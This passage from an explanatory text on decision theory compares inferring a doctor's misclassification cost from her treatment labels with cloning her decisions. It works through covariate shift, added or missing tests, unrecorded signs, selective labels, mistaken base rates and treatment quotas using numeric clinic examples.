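They also prove that when no available model is correct, the weighted estimate converges to the best available model, while the unweighted estimate can converge to a worse one. Unlike their guarantee for the unweighted estimate, their guarantee for the weighted one requires an upper limit on the weights. The analyst therefore has the most reason to use weights when the model is clearly too simple and no kind of target case is very rare in the source.

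### Estimating the weights

The analyst can estimate the weights without labels from the target. With one feature, comparing its frequencies in the source and target is enough. With many features, analysts commonly train a classifier to distinguish target cases from source cases. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives a case probability p of coming from the target, its weight is p/(1 − p).

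Features that have nothing to do with the disease can make these weights very noisy. Suppose winter patients are older and live in different streets, but neither fact affects their risk at a given temperature. The weights would still vary with age and address. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, calculate the effect in a model where only one feature affects the outcome and the learner must give every case the same probability. In one version of the model, the right probability in the target is 63.5%, but unweighted training settles on 50% however much data it has. Weighting corrects this, but each irrelevant feature that shifts as strongly as the relevant one multiplies the remaining error by 1.27 in large samples, so ten such features make it about 11 times as large.

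Jiao and colleagues therefore first train a network to find a few features that predict the outcome, then compute the weights from those features alone. This is safe only if the new features keep everything relevant to the risk. Summarizing temperature as "fever or no fever", for example, would group patients at 32 °C with those at 37 °C, and no weights could separate them again.

### Weighting in neural networks

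Large networks often fit every training label, which makes importance weights matter less. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Weighting had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect eventually disappeared. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of it, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), Xu, Ye and Ruan developed a theory of why the effect fades once a network can separate the training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same pattern with photographs of cats and dogs. That experiment is only indirect evidence about a change in case mix, because it weighted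 classes rather than kinds of case.

A network trained on the doctor's labels is especially likely to behave this way. She always gives the same label at the same temperature, so a flexible clone can fit all the labels and bring its loss close to zero under any weights. The clone is then right at the temperatures that occur in the source, but the weights may have little effect on what it does between and beyond them.

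Jiao and colleagues' experiments suggest that good features can matter more than weights. On Moon, a synthetic dataset, a network with learned features and no weights was right 84.8% of the time. Weights computed from the raw inputs lowered this to 81.6%, while weights from the learned features raised it to 91.1%. On Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources, weighting the learned features raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.9%.

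The results changed when the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ordinary unweighted training then scored higher than Jiao and colleagues' method in three of the four tests, each of which trained on three photo sources and predicted the remaining one. Unweighted training scored 95.8%, 87.5%, 100% and 91.5%, while Jiao and colleagues' method scored 85.9%, 76.9%, 83.4% and 100%. The weights may not explain the whole gap, because the two procedures also differ in other ways and the photo sources may differ in more than their case mix. Still, an analyst with a good pretrained network should compare any weighted version with plain training before relying on the weighted one.

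### When the source has no such cases

If the summer clinic has no patients at 32 °C, weighting cannot correct for their absence. The weighted average covers only patients at 37 °C and 40 °C, so it gives an error rate of zero for the clone with an upper cutoff, whose actual error rate in winter is 20%. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that, if every prediction has a positive loss, the weighted loss is too low whenever the target includes cases outside the source's range.

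They illustrate the problem with four squares arranged two by two. The training data fill the left-hand squares, with red points at the top and blue points at the bottom, and the target data cover all four. If the colours on the right match those on the left, a weighted classifier extends its horizontal boundary and works well. If the colours on the right are reversed, the classifier is right only half the time, no better than guessing. The training data are identical in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from them which case applies.

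*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the same point about probabilities. Outside the range of the source data, the source's conditional probability can take any value without changing the distribution of that data. Summer data therefore can't check the statement that "the risk at 32 °C stayed the same."

Extra assumptions can make extrapolation possible. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) assumes that the classes are well separated and that the target case is close enough to the source's range for its class to remain clear. This might work for a photograph taken in slightly worse light than any in the training data, but it would be wrong for body temperature, because a hypothermic patient's temperature is closer to those of the healthy patients in the summer files than to those of the feverish ones.

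Rare cases cause a milder form of the same problem. *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) studies methods that fill in a missing label from the most similar source cases. These methods can work even when extreme cases are more common in the target, but Viel shows that no estimator can improve at a good rate without some control on how well the source covers the target.

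The analyst can sometimes detect the problem without new labels, for example by looking for rules that fit the source equally well but disagree about the target. In the temperature example, treating only above 39 °C and treating both above 39 °C and below 35 °C give the same labels in a summer without hypothermic patients, but they disagree on 20% of winter patients. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) describes a research framework built on such comparisons, in which a program may return no rule when it can't certify that the rule will transfer. Even a certified rule's guarantee depends on how well a single rule could fit both the source and the target labels, which the analyst generally can't estimate without labels from the target.

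Fang and colleagues' remedy uses a small labelled sample from the target. A program trained to recognise source-like cases divides the sample in two. The method uses the source-like part to estimate the weights and adds the rest directly to the training data. In one test, the training data contained only the digits 0 to 3, and the task was to tell odd digits from even among all ten. With two labelled examples of each digit from the target, the method generally did better than the alternatives they tried. For a clone of the doctor, the equivalent would be asking her to label a few hypothermic patients.

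### The risk model must extrapolate too

Inferring c doesn't remove any of these problems, because the analyst still needs a risk estimate for every patient in the target. Suppose the analyst fits a logistic regression to outcomes from a summer without hypothermic patients. The model exactly matches the risks of 0.02 at 37 °C and 0.3 at 40 °C, but at 32 °C it predicts a risk of about 1 in 8,000 when the true risk is 0.4. Even with c known to be 0.1, the inferred-cost method leaves patients at 32 °C untreated, and its excess cost is 600 per 1,000, the same as the clone's.

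A risk model can also be too simple, like the clone with one cutoff. A logistic regression with temperature as its only input must predict a risk that always rises or always falls with temperature, even if the source contains plenty of cold patients. Weighting the files to match the winter mix would make the predicted risk fall as temperature rises, so the model would underestimate the danger of fever.

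To handle hypothermia, the clone needs the doctor's labels for cold patients, while the inferred-cost method needs those patients' outcomes, which could come from another hospital or a published study if the risks there are the same. The inferred-cost method can estimate c from patients with mild fevers, whose risks are close to 0.1, and apply it to patients at 32 °C whom the doctor has never seen. This assumes she weighs the two errors the same way for both kinds of patient.

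### When the source leaves c uncertain

A change in case mix can also greatly increase the harm from an uncertain estimate of c. Suppose another service has been taking every patient at the original clinic who scores between −0.05 and 1.69. All the remaining patients have risks below 0.03 or above 0.5. The doctor treats only the second group, so any c between 0.03 and 0.5 fits her labels. The density condition for estimating c fails because no patients have risks near 0.1, and more files from this clinic can't narrow the range.

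Suppose the analyst again reports the midpoint, here 0.265. This labels every patient at the source correctly. Then the other service closes, and half of the clinic's patients now have a score of 1 and a risk of 0.2. The analyst's rule leaves them untreated because 0.2 is below 0.265. The doctor's true c is 0.1, so each of these decisions has an excess cost of 9 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 1.0. The total excess cost is 500 per 1,000 patients, even though the analyst knows every risk exactly.

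A clone's data has the same gap, so its cutoff could lie anywhere between −0.05 and 1.69. With a cutoff at the midpoint of the scores, 0.82, the clone would correctly treat the patients who score 1. But the data supports that cutoff no better than the analyst's. A score of 0.82 corresponds to a risk of 0.15, and the analyst's midpoint differs only because it is halfway between risks rather than scores. If the doctor's c had been 0.3, the analyst's midpoint would have led to the right decision for these patients instead of the clone's.

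The analyst would do better to report the whole range from 0.03 to 0.5 and check which decisions depend on the value of c chosen within it. Every patient with a risk below 0.03 or above 0.5 gets the same label whichever value is chosen. For the patients who score 1, the analyst could ask the doctor whether she would treat one of them. If she would, c is at most 0.2, which settles the decision for all of them.

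### Which data would favour each method

Collecting new data often does more than choosing between the methods, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues give three small examples of how much is necessary. In each, the classes in both source and target depend on only one of two features, and the analyst doesn't know which:

- If one feature classifies the source badly, the analyst can discard it using source data alone.
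- If both classify the source well but the target cases resemble source cases on only one of them, unlabelled target cases show which to use.
- If both features pass these checks but give different labels in the target, the analyst needs some labelled target cases, though perhaps only a few.

Learning from the doctor's labels often takes fewer cases than learning from outcomes. If she judges consistently, one label shows what she would do with patients at 32 °C, whereas one outcome is weak evidence of whether their risk is above 0.1. To estimate that risk, the analyst might follow up 20 such patients, of whom about eight would turn out to be in danger. So if the doctor applies her own costs well and is available to label a sample of the new cases, updating the clone may be the quickest solution.

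Outcome data favour inferring the doctor's costs when she is unavailable or the new cases are too varied for her to label. Hospital records might cover thousands of hypothermic patients treated by other people, whose decisions reflect different costs. A clone of this doctor can't use those decisions as if they were hers, but a risk model can use the outcomes, provided that treatment didn't change what the records count as the true class.

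## When the available information changes

When a clinic gains or loses a source of information, a patient's estimated risk can change even though their health has not. The threshold rule still applies, with the same c and the new risks. The clone only maps the old inputs to labels, so the analyst has to decide how to handle any added or missing input.

### A new test arrives

Suppose the doctor also sees some patients knowing only that they have a certain symptom. One in five of them has the disease, so each has a risk of 0.2, and with c = 0.1 she treats them all. Of every 1,000 such patients, 800 are healthy and are treated unnecessarily, and she misses nobody. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, her errors total 800.

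The clinic then buys a test that is positive for 90% of diseased patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity).

| Test result | Diseased | Healthy | Risk | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 180 | 80 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Negative | 20 | 720 | 0.027 | 0 |

Applying c = 0.1 to the new risks gives 80 false alarms and 20 misses, for a cost of 80 + 9 × 20 = 260. The clone has no input for the test result and still treats everyone, at a cost of 800. Retraining the clone would require labels the doctor gave after seeing the test results.

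The analyst could not have inferred a useful c from the symptomatic patients alone. The doctor treated all of them at a risk of 0.2, which shows only that c is at most 0.2. A doctor with c = 0.02 would also have treated them all, and would have kept treating them after a negative test, because the remaining risk of 0.027 is above her threshold. The analyst therefore needs evidence that c is above 0.027. The labels for the ten patients from the original clinic show that it is between 0.084 and 0.121. A rough estimate is good enough, because any c between 0.027 and 0.69 leads to the same decisions here.

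The analyst also needs the test's accuracy, which could come from a trial at another hospital. Moderate errors in this estimate are harmless. If the specificity is 90%, for example, it is right to leave patients who test negative untreated as long as the sensitivity is above 60%.

The test is also useful at the original clinic, where the doctor has each patient's score. Suppose the test's errors are unrelated to the score within both the diseased group and the healthy group. A positive result then multiplies the odds of disease by 9, and a negative result divides them by 9. The single cutoff of 0.59 becomes −0.50 for patients who test positive and 1.69 for those who test negative. The best rule's cost falls from 365 per 1,000 to 166, while the clone's stays at 365.

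If the risks are correct, new information can't raise the threshold rule's expected cost, because the rule can always give both results the same label. The clone's excess cost therefore grows or stays the same when information improves.

### A measurement disappears

Suppose the doctor has used the score and the test together for years, and a clone has learned both cutoffs. The supplier then stops making the test. The clone still needs a test result, so the analyst fills in the most common one, negative. The clone now applies a cutoff of 1.69 to everyone, at a cost of 719. If the analyst instead recomputes the risk from the score alone and applies c = 0.1, the cutoff returns to 0.59, at a cost of 365.

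Retraining the clone without the test results doesn't help. The doctor treated patients who scored between −0.50 and 1.69 only if they tested positive. At every score in that range, fewer than half tested positive, so the most common label is 0 and the retrained clone also switches at 1.69.

The retrained clone makes the wrong choice for patients with a score of 1, for example. Of the earlier patients with that score, 26% tested positive and had a risk of 0.69, while 74% tested negative and had a risk of 0.027. The doctor treated 26% of them, so the clone predicts that she wouldn't treat a new patient with the same score. But their average risk is 0.2, and a doctor with c = 0.1 who can't tell them apart should treat them all. The clone predicts what she would most probably have done with the test, which differs from what her costs imply without it. The analyst could correct the clone by having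 it recommend treatment whenever the doctor used to treat at least 18% of patients with the same score, but calculating that threshold requires c and the risks.

The inferred-cost method makes the same mistake if the analyst fills in a negative result for the missing test and reads the risk from the old model. To avoid this, the analyst must either fit a new disease model using only the score or average the old model's risks over patients with that score. Both approaches assume that a missing result provides no information. If staff skip the test for patients who look well, a missing result is evidence that the patient is healthy, and the analyst should include that evidence in the model.

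Filling in a missing value is sometimes harmless. If the clinic lost the score but kept the test, the analyst could fill in the average score of 0.4, which lies between the two cutoffs. The clone would then treat everyone who tested positive and nobody else. The threshold rule would do the same, at a cost of 260.

### Information the expert ignored

Suppose instead that the test result is in every file but the doctor never looks at it. An analyst who doesn't know this will calculate risks from both the score and the test. A patient with a score of 0.7 and a negative test has a risk of 0.015, and one with a score of 0.5 and a positive test has a risk of 0.45. The doctor treated the first patient but not the second, so no value of c explains both labels.

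Laidlaw and Russell deal with this by assuming that the expert chooses the best rule for her c from a restricted set of rules. Here the set contains every rule that depends only on the score. Their method requires that raising c never moves a patient from untreated to treated. They call this property monotonicity, and it needs to hold only for the rules in the set that are best for some value of c. Any set of rules based on a fixed selection of features meets the condition, as does any set that applies different cutoffs to one formula.

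Under this condition, each patient has a single value of c at which the best available rule stops treating them, which Laidlaw and Russell call the induced posterior probability. The expert treats patients whose induced posterior is above her own c and does not treat those whose induced posterior is below it. For an expert who uses only some of the features, the induced posterior is the risk given those features. The two patients above therefore have induced posteriors of 0.121 and 0.084, and their labels are consistent again.

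The analyst can estimate c as before, using the induced posterior instead of the risk. Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.7 gives the same formula for how many decisions are enough as for an optimal expert, except that p_c now measures how common induced posteriors near c are. For the doctor who ignores the test, the induced posteriors are distributed exactly as the risks were before the clinic had the test, so 124 decisions are still enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95% probability.

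Once the analyst has c, there is no reason to use only the information the doctor used. Applying c = 0.1 to risks based on both the score and the test gives a cost of 166 per 1,000, compared with 365 for both the doctor's own decisions and a perfect clone. The analyst does better than the doctor by using information she left out and weighing the errors with the c inferred from her labels.

The restricted set can also describe an expert who gives a feature the wrong weight. At this clinic, a positive result shifts the cutoff by 2.2 points compared with a negative one. A doctor might count it as only one point, add that to the score and choose the best cutoff for the total. If the analyst knows how she combines the result with the score, the same theorem applies.

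Before improving on the expert's decisions, the analyst should find out why the expert ignored the information. Staff may have entered the test result after she made her decision, in which case it wouldn't be available in time for new patients either. Or she may know that the test is unreliable on her ward. The method also assumes that she knows the risk at each score and makes the best possible use of the information she does consider.

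### When the analyst does not know what she ignored

An emergency-room doctor might rely on blood pressure and heart rate, or on those plus a heart tracing, and the file may not show which. The analyst then has to find a set of features and a value of c that together reproduce the labels. In Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.10, the sufficient number of decisions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, is

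(α/ε + 1/ε²) · (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c.

Here d is an upper bound on the VC dimension of the candidate rules, a standard measure of how many patterns of labels they can produce. The constant α bounds how fast the candidate sets of rules can diverge as c changes. When ε is small, the term 1/ε² dominates, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions rather than twice as many.

The square appears because the analyst may have chosen slightly the wrong rule. If the set of rules is known, one patient with a risk just above c and one just below are enough. Otherwise, the estimate of c depends on the disease rate among patients near the boundary of the analyst's chosen rule. The group with risks between c and c + ε contains a share of about p_c ε of all patients. To estimate the group's disease rate to within about ε, the analyst can misplace only a share of about ε of the group, or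 p_c ε² of all patients. At the clinic, with ε = 0.02, the group is about 3% of patients, but the analyst can misplace only about 0.06% of patients. Laidlaw and Russell prove that some problems do require a number of decisions proportional to 1/ε².

Recording many features is less of a problem. If the expert uses s features out of n, the term for the complexity of the rules grows with s · log n. Going from 10 recorded features to 1,000 triples that term if s stays the same. To obtain this guarantee, the analyst chooses the smallest set of features that reproduces all the labels.

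Sometimes no number of decisions is enough to infer an expert's costs. Laidlaw and Russell construct an example with two measurements that are always both positive or both negative. A patient's risk is 0.4 when only the first measurement is known and it is zero, and 0.6 when only the second is known and it is zero. An expert who looks only at the first and has c = 0.4 treats every patient for whom it is positive. An expert who looks only at the second and has c = 0.6 treats the same patients, so their labels are identical. But the first expert thinks a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second thinks the reverse.

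The theorem excludes such cases with its condition on α. Laidlaw and Russell show that this condition holds if the risks near each possible threshold aren't too concentrated and every other set of features gives either the same risks as the expert's features or rules that differ from hers on at least some minimum share of patients. An analyst who suspects a problem could ask the expert which measurement she uses, or have her label an invented file in which the two measurements have opposite signs. Her answer matters for transfer because the two experts would disagree about any real patients like that in the target.

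### Signs that never reach the file

At another clinic, the doctor examines patients in person and notices things that nobody writes down. Among patients whose recorded information gives a risk of 0.05, one fifth have a visible sign of illness and a true risk of 0.15, while the rest have a risk of 0.025. With c = 0.1, she treats only the patients with the sign. She looks inconsistent to the analyst, who sees identical files with different labels.

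The table gives the results for 1,000 patients with this file.

| Rule | Healthy patients treated | Diseased patients missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, who sees the sign | 170 | 20 | 350 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 50 | 450 |
| Treat a random fifth | 190 | 40 | 550 |
| Treat everyone | 950 | 0 | 950 |

The clone scores these patients at 0.2, so it treats none of them at the usual threshold of 0.5. The threshold rule with c = 0.1 and a risk of 0.05 also treats none. Both have a total cost 100 higher than the doctor's because neither has the sign as an input, and treating nobody is the best anyone can do with this file. An analyst might instead draw labels at random so that the clone matches the doctor's treatment rate, but this would add another 100 to the total cost because the clone would choose its fifth of the patients at random.

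The hidden sign can also bias the inferred cost. Suppose 60% of diseased patients and 17.9% of healthy ones have the sign, whatever the rest of the file contains. These rates give the figures above at a recorded risk of 0.05. The doctor then treats patients with the sign at a recorded risk of 0.032 or more, and patients without it at 0.186 or more. Between those values she treats only the patients with the sign, who make up about a fifth to a quarter of the total.

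An analyst who takes c to be the recorded risk at which the doctor starts to treat more than half of patients would estimate 0.186. Boland and Lehmann defined their thresholds in a similar way, but their specialists saw only the written cases. Here the estimate implies that a miss is 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm, but the doctor thinks it is nine times as bad. The estimate would also be wrong in other settings. At the original clinic, where the doctor sees only the score, using 0.186 instead of 0.1 would add 37 per 1,000 to the cost.

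Now suppose that in the target the sign is present in 80% of patients with this file, while the risks with and without it stay at 0.15 and 0.025. The average risk for the file rises from 0.05 to 0.125, so a rule that can't use the sign should now recommend treatment for all of these patients.

| Rule in the target | Decision | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, who sees the sign | treat those with the sign | 725 |
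| c = 0.1, updated risk of 0.125 | treat everyone | 875 |
| c = 0.1, old risk of 0.05 | treat nobody | 1,125 |
| c = 0.186, updated risk of 0.125 | treat nobody | 1,125 |
| Clone | treat nobody | 1,125 |

The clone performs worse than the inferred-cost method only if the analyst has updated the risks and avoided the bias in c. Otherwise the two methods make the same mistake. The recorded features could look the same as before, so comparing source and target files would not reveal the change. If the sign became rarer, treating nobody would remain the best decision for this file, and neither method would lose anything.

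Recording the sign solves the problem for both methods. If that isn't possible, the analyst can have the doctor label written files without seeing the patients, so that both have the same information. This gives an unbiased estimate of c, but the rule still can't use the sign.

If outcomes are available for every patient, the analyst can also use the doctor's label as evidence of what she saw. Among patients with a recorded risk of 0.05, 15% of those she treated and 2.5% of those she left untreated turn out to be diseased. c must therefore lie between 0.025 and 0.15, by the reasoning Rambachan applied to judges. Patients with other recorded risks narrow the range. Untreated patients with a recorded risk just below 0.186 have a true risk just below 0.1, and treated patients with a recorded risk just above 0.032 have a true risk just above 0.1, so with enough patients the limits converge on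 the correct value of c.

### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

The expert's decision often determines whether anyone learns the true class, as with the judges Rambachan studied. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where "labels" means outcomes, not the expert's decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the problem in social policy, with bail as its main example. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for reports that staff decided to investigate.

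*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains what a model learns when outcomes are recorded only for people the expert selected. It estimates the chance of the outcome among selected people with given features, instead of among all people with those features. The two probabilities are equal if the expert's decision depends only on the recorded features, but they can differ if she also uses other information.

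Suppose the clinic with the hidden sign confirms the disease only in patients whom the doctor treats. Among patients with a recorded risk of 0.05, the analyst sees outcomes only for the fifth with the sign, so the model learns a risk of 0.15. Even with the correct c of 0.1, the inferred-cost method would then treat everyone, at a cost of 950, more than twice the clone's 450. If the clinic learned outcomes only for untreated patients, as courts do for released defendants, the model would learn a risk of 0.025. The missing outcomes don't affect the clone's training, because every file has a label from the doctor.

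Missing outcomes cause difficulties even when the doctor sees nothing beyond the file. Suppose the original clinic has outcomes only for patients who scored 0.59 or more. The analyst can estimate the risk at those scores, which gives an upper limit on c of about 0.1. A lower limit requires the risks of untreated patients, which the analyst can only extrapolate from the model. If conditions later change, the direction of the change determines whether the clinic's outcomes can be used to check the model near the new cutoff. In the town where the disease is rarer, the best cutoff is 1.85, and the clinic's records cover patients on both sides of it. If the disease became more common, the best cutoff would fall below 0.59, where the clinic has no outcomes.

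The decision may also change the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* treats such "intervention effects" as a separate problem from missing outcomes. A treated patient might recover before anyone confirms the disease, so the records would show a correct treatment as a false alarm. A judge's bail decision raises a similar problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that many arguments over cash bail concern its effect on the defendant's behaviour. When the decision has such an effect, a single Y fixed in advance can't describe the case, and the analyst would need to know the outcome under each possible decision before using the cost matrix.

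Differences between experts can replace some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes bail research that used the nearly random assignment of judges to cases. Because some judges released more people than others, researchers could compare an algorithm's recommendations with the judges' decisions. Later work applied the approach to immigration detention.

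The same idea works at the clinic with the hidden sign. Suppose patients with a recorded risk of 0.05 go at random to the doctor or to a colleague who treats everyone, and the clinic still confirms the disease only in treated patients. The colleague finds the disease in 5% of patients. The doctor treats 20% of her patients and finds the disease in 15% of those, or 3% of all her patients. Because assignment is random, about 5% of her patients are diseased too, so the other 2% must be among the 80% she left untreated. The risk among untreated patients, which the analyst was missing, is therefore 2.5%, and this gives the lower limit of 0.025 on c.

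If no colleague treats everyone, the analyst may get only a range for the overall disease rate. Suppose the most active colleague treats 60% of these patients and finds the disease in 4% of all those assigned to her. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40% could have the disease, so the overall rate is between 4% and 44%. The risk among the doctor's untreated patients could be as low as 1.25%, which lowers the lower limit on c to 0.0125. Assumptions about how the colleague chooses whom to treat could narrow the range, but the analyst can't confirm them from the records.

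*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using experts' judgement where they consistently agree. If every expert leaves a kind of case alone, the analyst assumes that the outcome would have been negative, and uses recorded outcomes for the rest. This may be reasonable for predicting an outcome that experts can foresee with confidence. It works badly for inferring costs, because the risks are meant to explain the decisions but are partly derived from them. At the original clinic, it would give a patient who scored 0.5 a risk of 0 instead of 0.084. Any c above 0 would then explain why the doctor left that patient untreated, so the lower limit on c would disappear.

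An analyst who can still collect data has a more direct option. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* mentions methods in which the decision-maker makes some decisions in order to learn their outcomes. A clinic may be able to do this without changing anyone's treatment, by testing a random sample of the patients it leaves untreated. Of 400 untreated patients with a recorded risk of 0.05, about 10 would have the disease. This would be enough to show that their risk is well below 0.1 and that the doctor was right to treat them differently from the patients with the sign.

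## When the expert is not applying one fixed cost

An analyst who infers c assumes that the doctor knows the risks and compares them with one fixed threshold. A doctor who misjudges the risks, or who decides on some other basis, may still produce labels that switch cleanly at one score. The analyst will then find a value of c that fits every label but does not match how she weighs the two errors.

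### A wrong belief can look like a different cost

Suppose the doctor at the clinic thinks that 10% of her patients have the disease, but 20% actually do. Her c is still 0.1, and she knows what each score implies, but she starts from prior odds of 1/9 instead of 1/4. She treats when (1/9) · e^(2x − 2) is at least 1/9, so her cutoff is 1.

The analyst knows the real base rate, and at that rate a patient with a score of 1 has a risk of 0.2. The doctor's labels switch at that score, so the analyst infers c = 0.2 and concludes that the doctor considers a miss only four times as bad as a false alarm.

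The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let L(x) be the factor by which a score of x multiplies the odds of disease. The doctor switches where her believed prior odds times L(x) equal c/(1 − c). At that same score, the analyst calculates the actual prior odds times L(x). Dividing one by the other removes L(x), which leaves

inferred cost odds = true cost odds × (actual prior odds / believed prior odds),

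where the cost odds are c/(1 − c). Here that is 1/9 × (1/4)/(1/9) = 1/4, or c = 0.2. The formula applies to any test, because the test's accuracy has dropped out.

We cannot use the clinic's labels to separate a doctor's belief about the base rate from her cost. A score of 1 is equally common among diseased and healthy patients, so it leaves the prior odds unchanged. Any doctor whose c equals what she believes the base rate to be will therefore use 1 as her cutoff. A doctor who believes the base rate is 10% and has a c of 0.1 gives every patient the same label as one who believes it is 50% and considers the two errors equally bad, which is a c of 0.5.

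Psychologists meet the same problem in signal detection theory, their standard model of yes-or-no judgements from noisy evidence. They call the cutoff the "criterion" and measure it from the midpoint between the two groups. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for the best criterion that multiplies the ratio of the prior probabilities by the ratio of the payoffs, so their effects add when we take logarithms. For the doctor with correct beliefs, the rarity of the disease moves the cutoff up from the midpoint by 0.69 and her costs move it down by 1.10, leaving it at 0.59. For the doctor who believes 10%, both movements are 1.10, so the cutoff stays at the midpoint.

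If the mistaken doctor moves to the town where 2% of patients have the disease, her labels there depend on what she believes about the town.

| Base rate she believes in the town | Her cutoff | Rule that predicts her labels | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, which is correct | 1.85 | c = 0.1 with the town's risks | 111 |
| 0.9%, too low by the same factor in the odds as before | 2.25 | c = 0.2 with the town's risks | 120 |
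| 10%, as at the clinic | 1.00 | the clone | 184 |

Each rule correctly predicts her labels under one of these beliefs, but the labels from the clinic don't show which belief she will hold. The inferred-cost method serves her values better than the clone, even though the cost it infers is wrong. It leads to 120 per 1,000, compared with 111 for the true cost and 184 for the clone. It does better than the clone because it corrects for the move to the town, which changed the odds by a factor of 12.25, although it doesn't correct for her mistake, which changed them by a factor of 2.25.

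The clone can also do better than the inferred cost. Suppose the doctor had believed that only 2% of the clinic's patients were diseased. Her cutoff at the clinic would have been 1.85, and the analyst would have inferred a c of 0.576. In the town, where 2% is the true rate, the clone would use the best possible cutoff at a cost of 111, while the inferred cost would lead to a cutoff of 3.10 and a cost of 157. More generally, the clone has the right cutoff whenever the target's base rate equals the one the expert believed at the source.

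An analyst who learns what the doctor believes can reverse the formula. If the doctor says that about one patient in ten has the disease, multiplying the inferred odds of 1/4 by (1/9)/(1/4) recovers the true 1/9. This works only if her report is honest and fairly accurate, and she may never have put the belief into numbers.

A doctor who knows the base rate may still respond to risks in a distorted way. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not minimise expected cost at all, and leave prospect theory, an alternative model from behavioural economics, to future work. Suppose the doctor's c is 0.1, but she responds to a risk of 0.05 as if it were 0.1. She then starts treating at a risk of 0.05, and the analyst infers c = 0.05. Unlike a mistaken base rate, this distortion depends only on the risk. If it stays the same in the town, the inferred 0.05 will predict her labels there, although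 it overstates how much she minds a miss.

### A quota can look like a cost

Suppose the clinic can treat only 5% of its patients and chooses those with the highest scores. At a base rate of 20%, the cutoff is a score of 2.72, where the risk is 0.89. An analyst who mistook that risk for a threshold the clinic had chosen would conclude that the clinic considers a false alarm almost eight times as bad as a miss. In the town, the top 5% score 1.76 or more, and the risk at 1.76 is only 0.09. The same analyst would now conclude that the clinic considers a miss more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, although its view of the two errors has not changed.

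If the staff have the same c as the doctor, the rules perform as follows in the town.

| Rule in the town | Cutoff | Patients treated per 1,000 | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost inferred at the clinic, c = 0.89 | 3.97 | 0.5 | 176 |
| Clone of the clinic's labels | 2.72 | 8 | 141 |
| Treat the top 5% | 1.76 | 50 | 111 |
| True cost, c = 0.1 | 1.85 | 43 | 111 |

The inferred-cost method does worst here. It treats the shortage of places as a dislike of unnecessary treatment. When it applies that dislike in a town with few diseased patients, it leaves nearly every place empty. The clone does somewhat better but still leaves most places empty. Predicting the clinic's labels requires a rule based on each patient's rank, which neither method learns.

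With the scaled costs, treating a patient with risk q lowers the expected cost by q − c, so a clinic with too few places should treat the patients for whom q − c is largest. The last patient it treats has a q − c of 0.89 − 0.1 = 0.79, and one more place would lower the expected cost by about the same amount. The observed threshold of 0.89 is therefore the staff's c plus the value of a place, and that value changes with the number of sick people competing for places.

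What the labels reveal also depends on whether 5% is a ceiling or a target. If it is a ceiling, the staff in the town would stop at a risk of 0.1, treat 43 patients per 1,000 and leave seven places unused. Their labels would then reveal the true c. If they must fill every place, they treat some patients whose risk is slightly below 0.1, and no number of labels from either clinic alone will show what they would choose without the rule.

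### "Nearly optimal" is too weak an assumption

If an analyst allows for such problems by assuming only that the doctor does nearly as well as possible, even unlimited labels may not determine c. Laidlaw and Russell show this in an appendix (Lemma C.1), where they let an expert's expected cost exceed the best achievable by at most Δ. For any Δ greater than 0 and up to 1, any ε below ¼ and any method of estimation, there is a problem on which the estimate is off by ε or more at least half the time.

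The proof uses one rule that suits two sets of values. Let ε = 0.2 and Δ = 0.01. Suppose 0.8% of cases have risks spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest have a risk of exactly 0 or 1. For an expert with c = 0.3, the best rule is to label a case positive when its risk is at least 0.3. For an expert with c = 0.7, this rule mislabels only cases with risks between 0.3 and 0.7. These make up 0.4% of all cases, and each adds at most 0.4 to the cost, so the excess is at most 0.0016, which is within the allowance of 0.01. Both experts may therefore use the rule and label every case identically, so any estimate of c from their labels must be off by at least 0.2 for one of them.

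This example has enough cases near both thresholds that an expert who followed her own threshold exactly would reveal it. The problem arises because she is allowed to depart from it in any way, as long as the total cost stays small.

At the clinic, the doctor who mistook the base rate used a cutoff of 1, which gives a scaled cost of 41.3 per 1,000 patients, compared with 36.5 for the best rule. An analyst who wanted to allow for mistakes like hers would have to accept an excess cost of about 5 per 1,000. Her labels would then fit every c from about 0.10 to 0.33. That range barely includes the true value, and it also includes the value at which a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm.

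The analyst needs an assumption about the kind of mistake the expert makes. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the analyst can recover c from the labels of an expert who ignores a test but otherwise decides well, even if ignoring the test leads to much worse decisions. The analyst can also recover c when a doctor's base rate is wrong by a known factor. A small mistake of unknown form can leave more doubt about c than a large mistake of known form.

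### When the costs really do change

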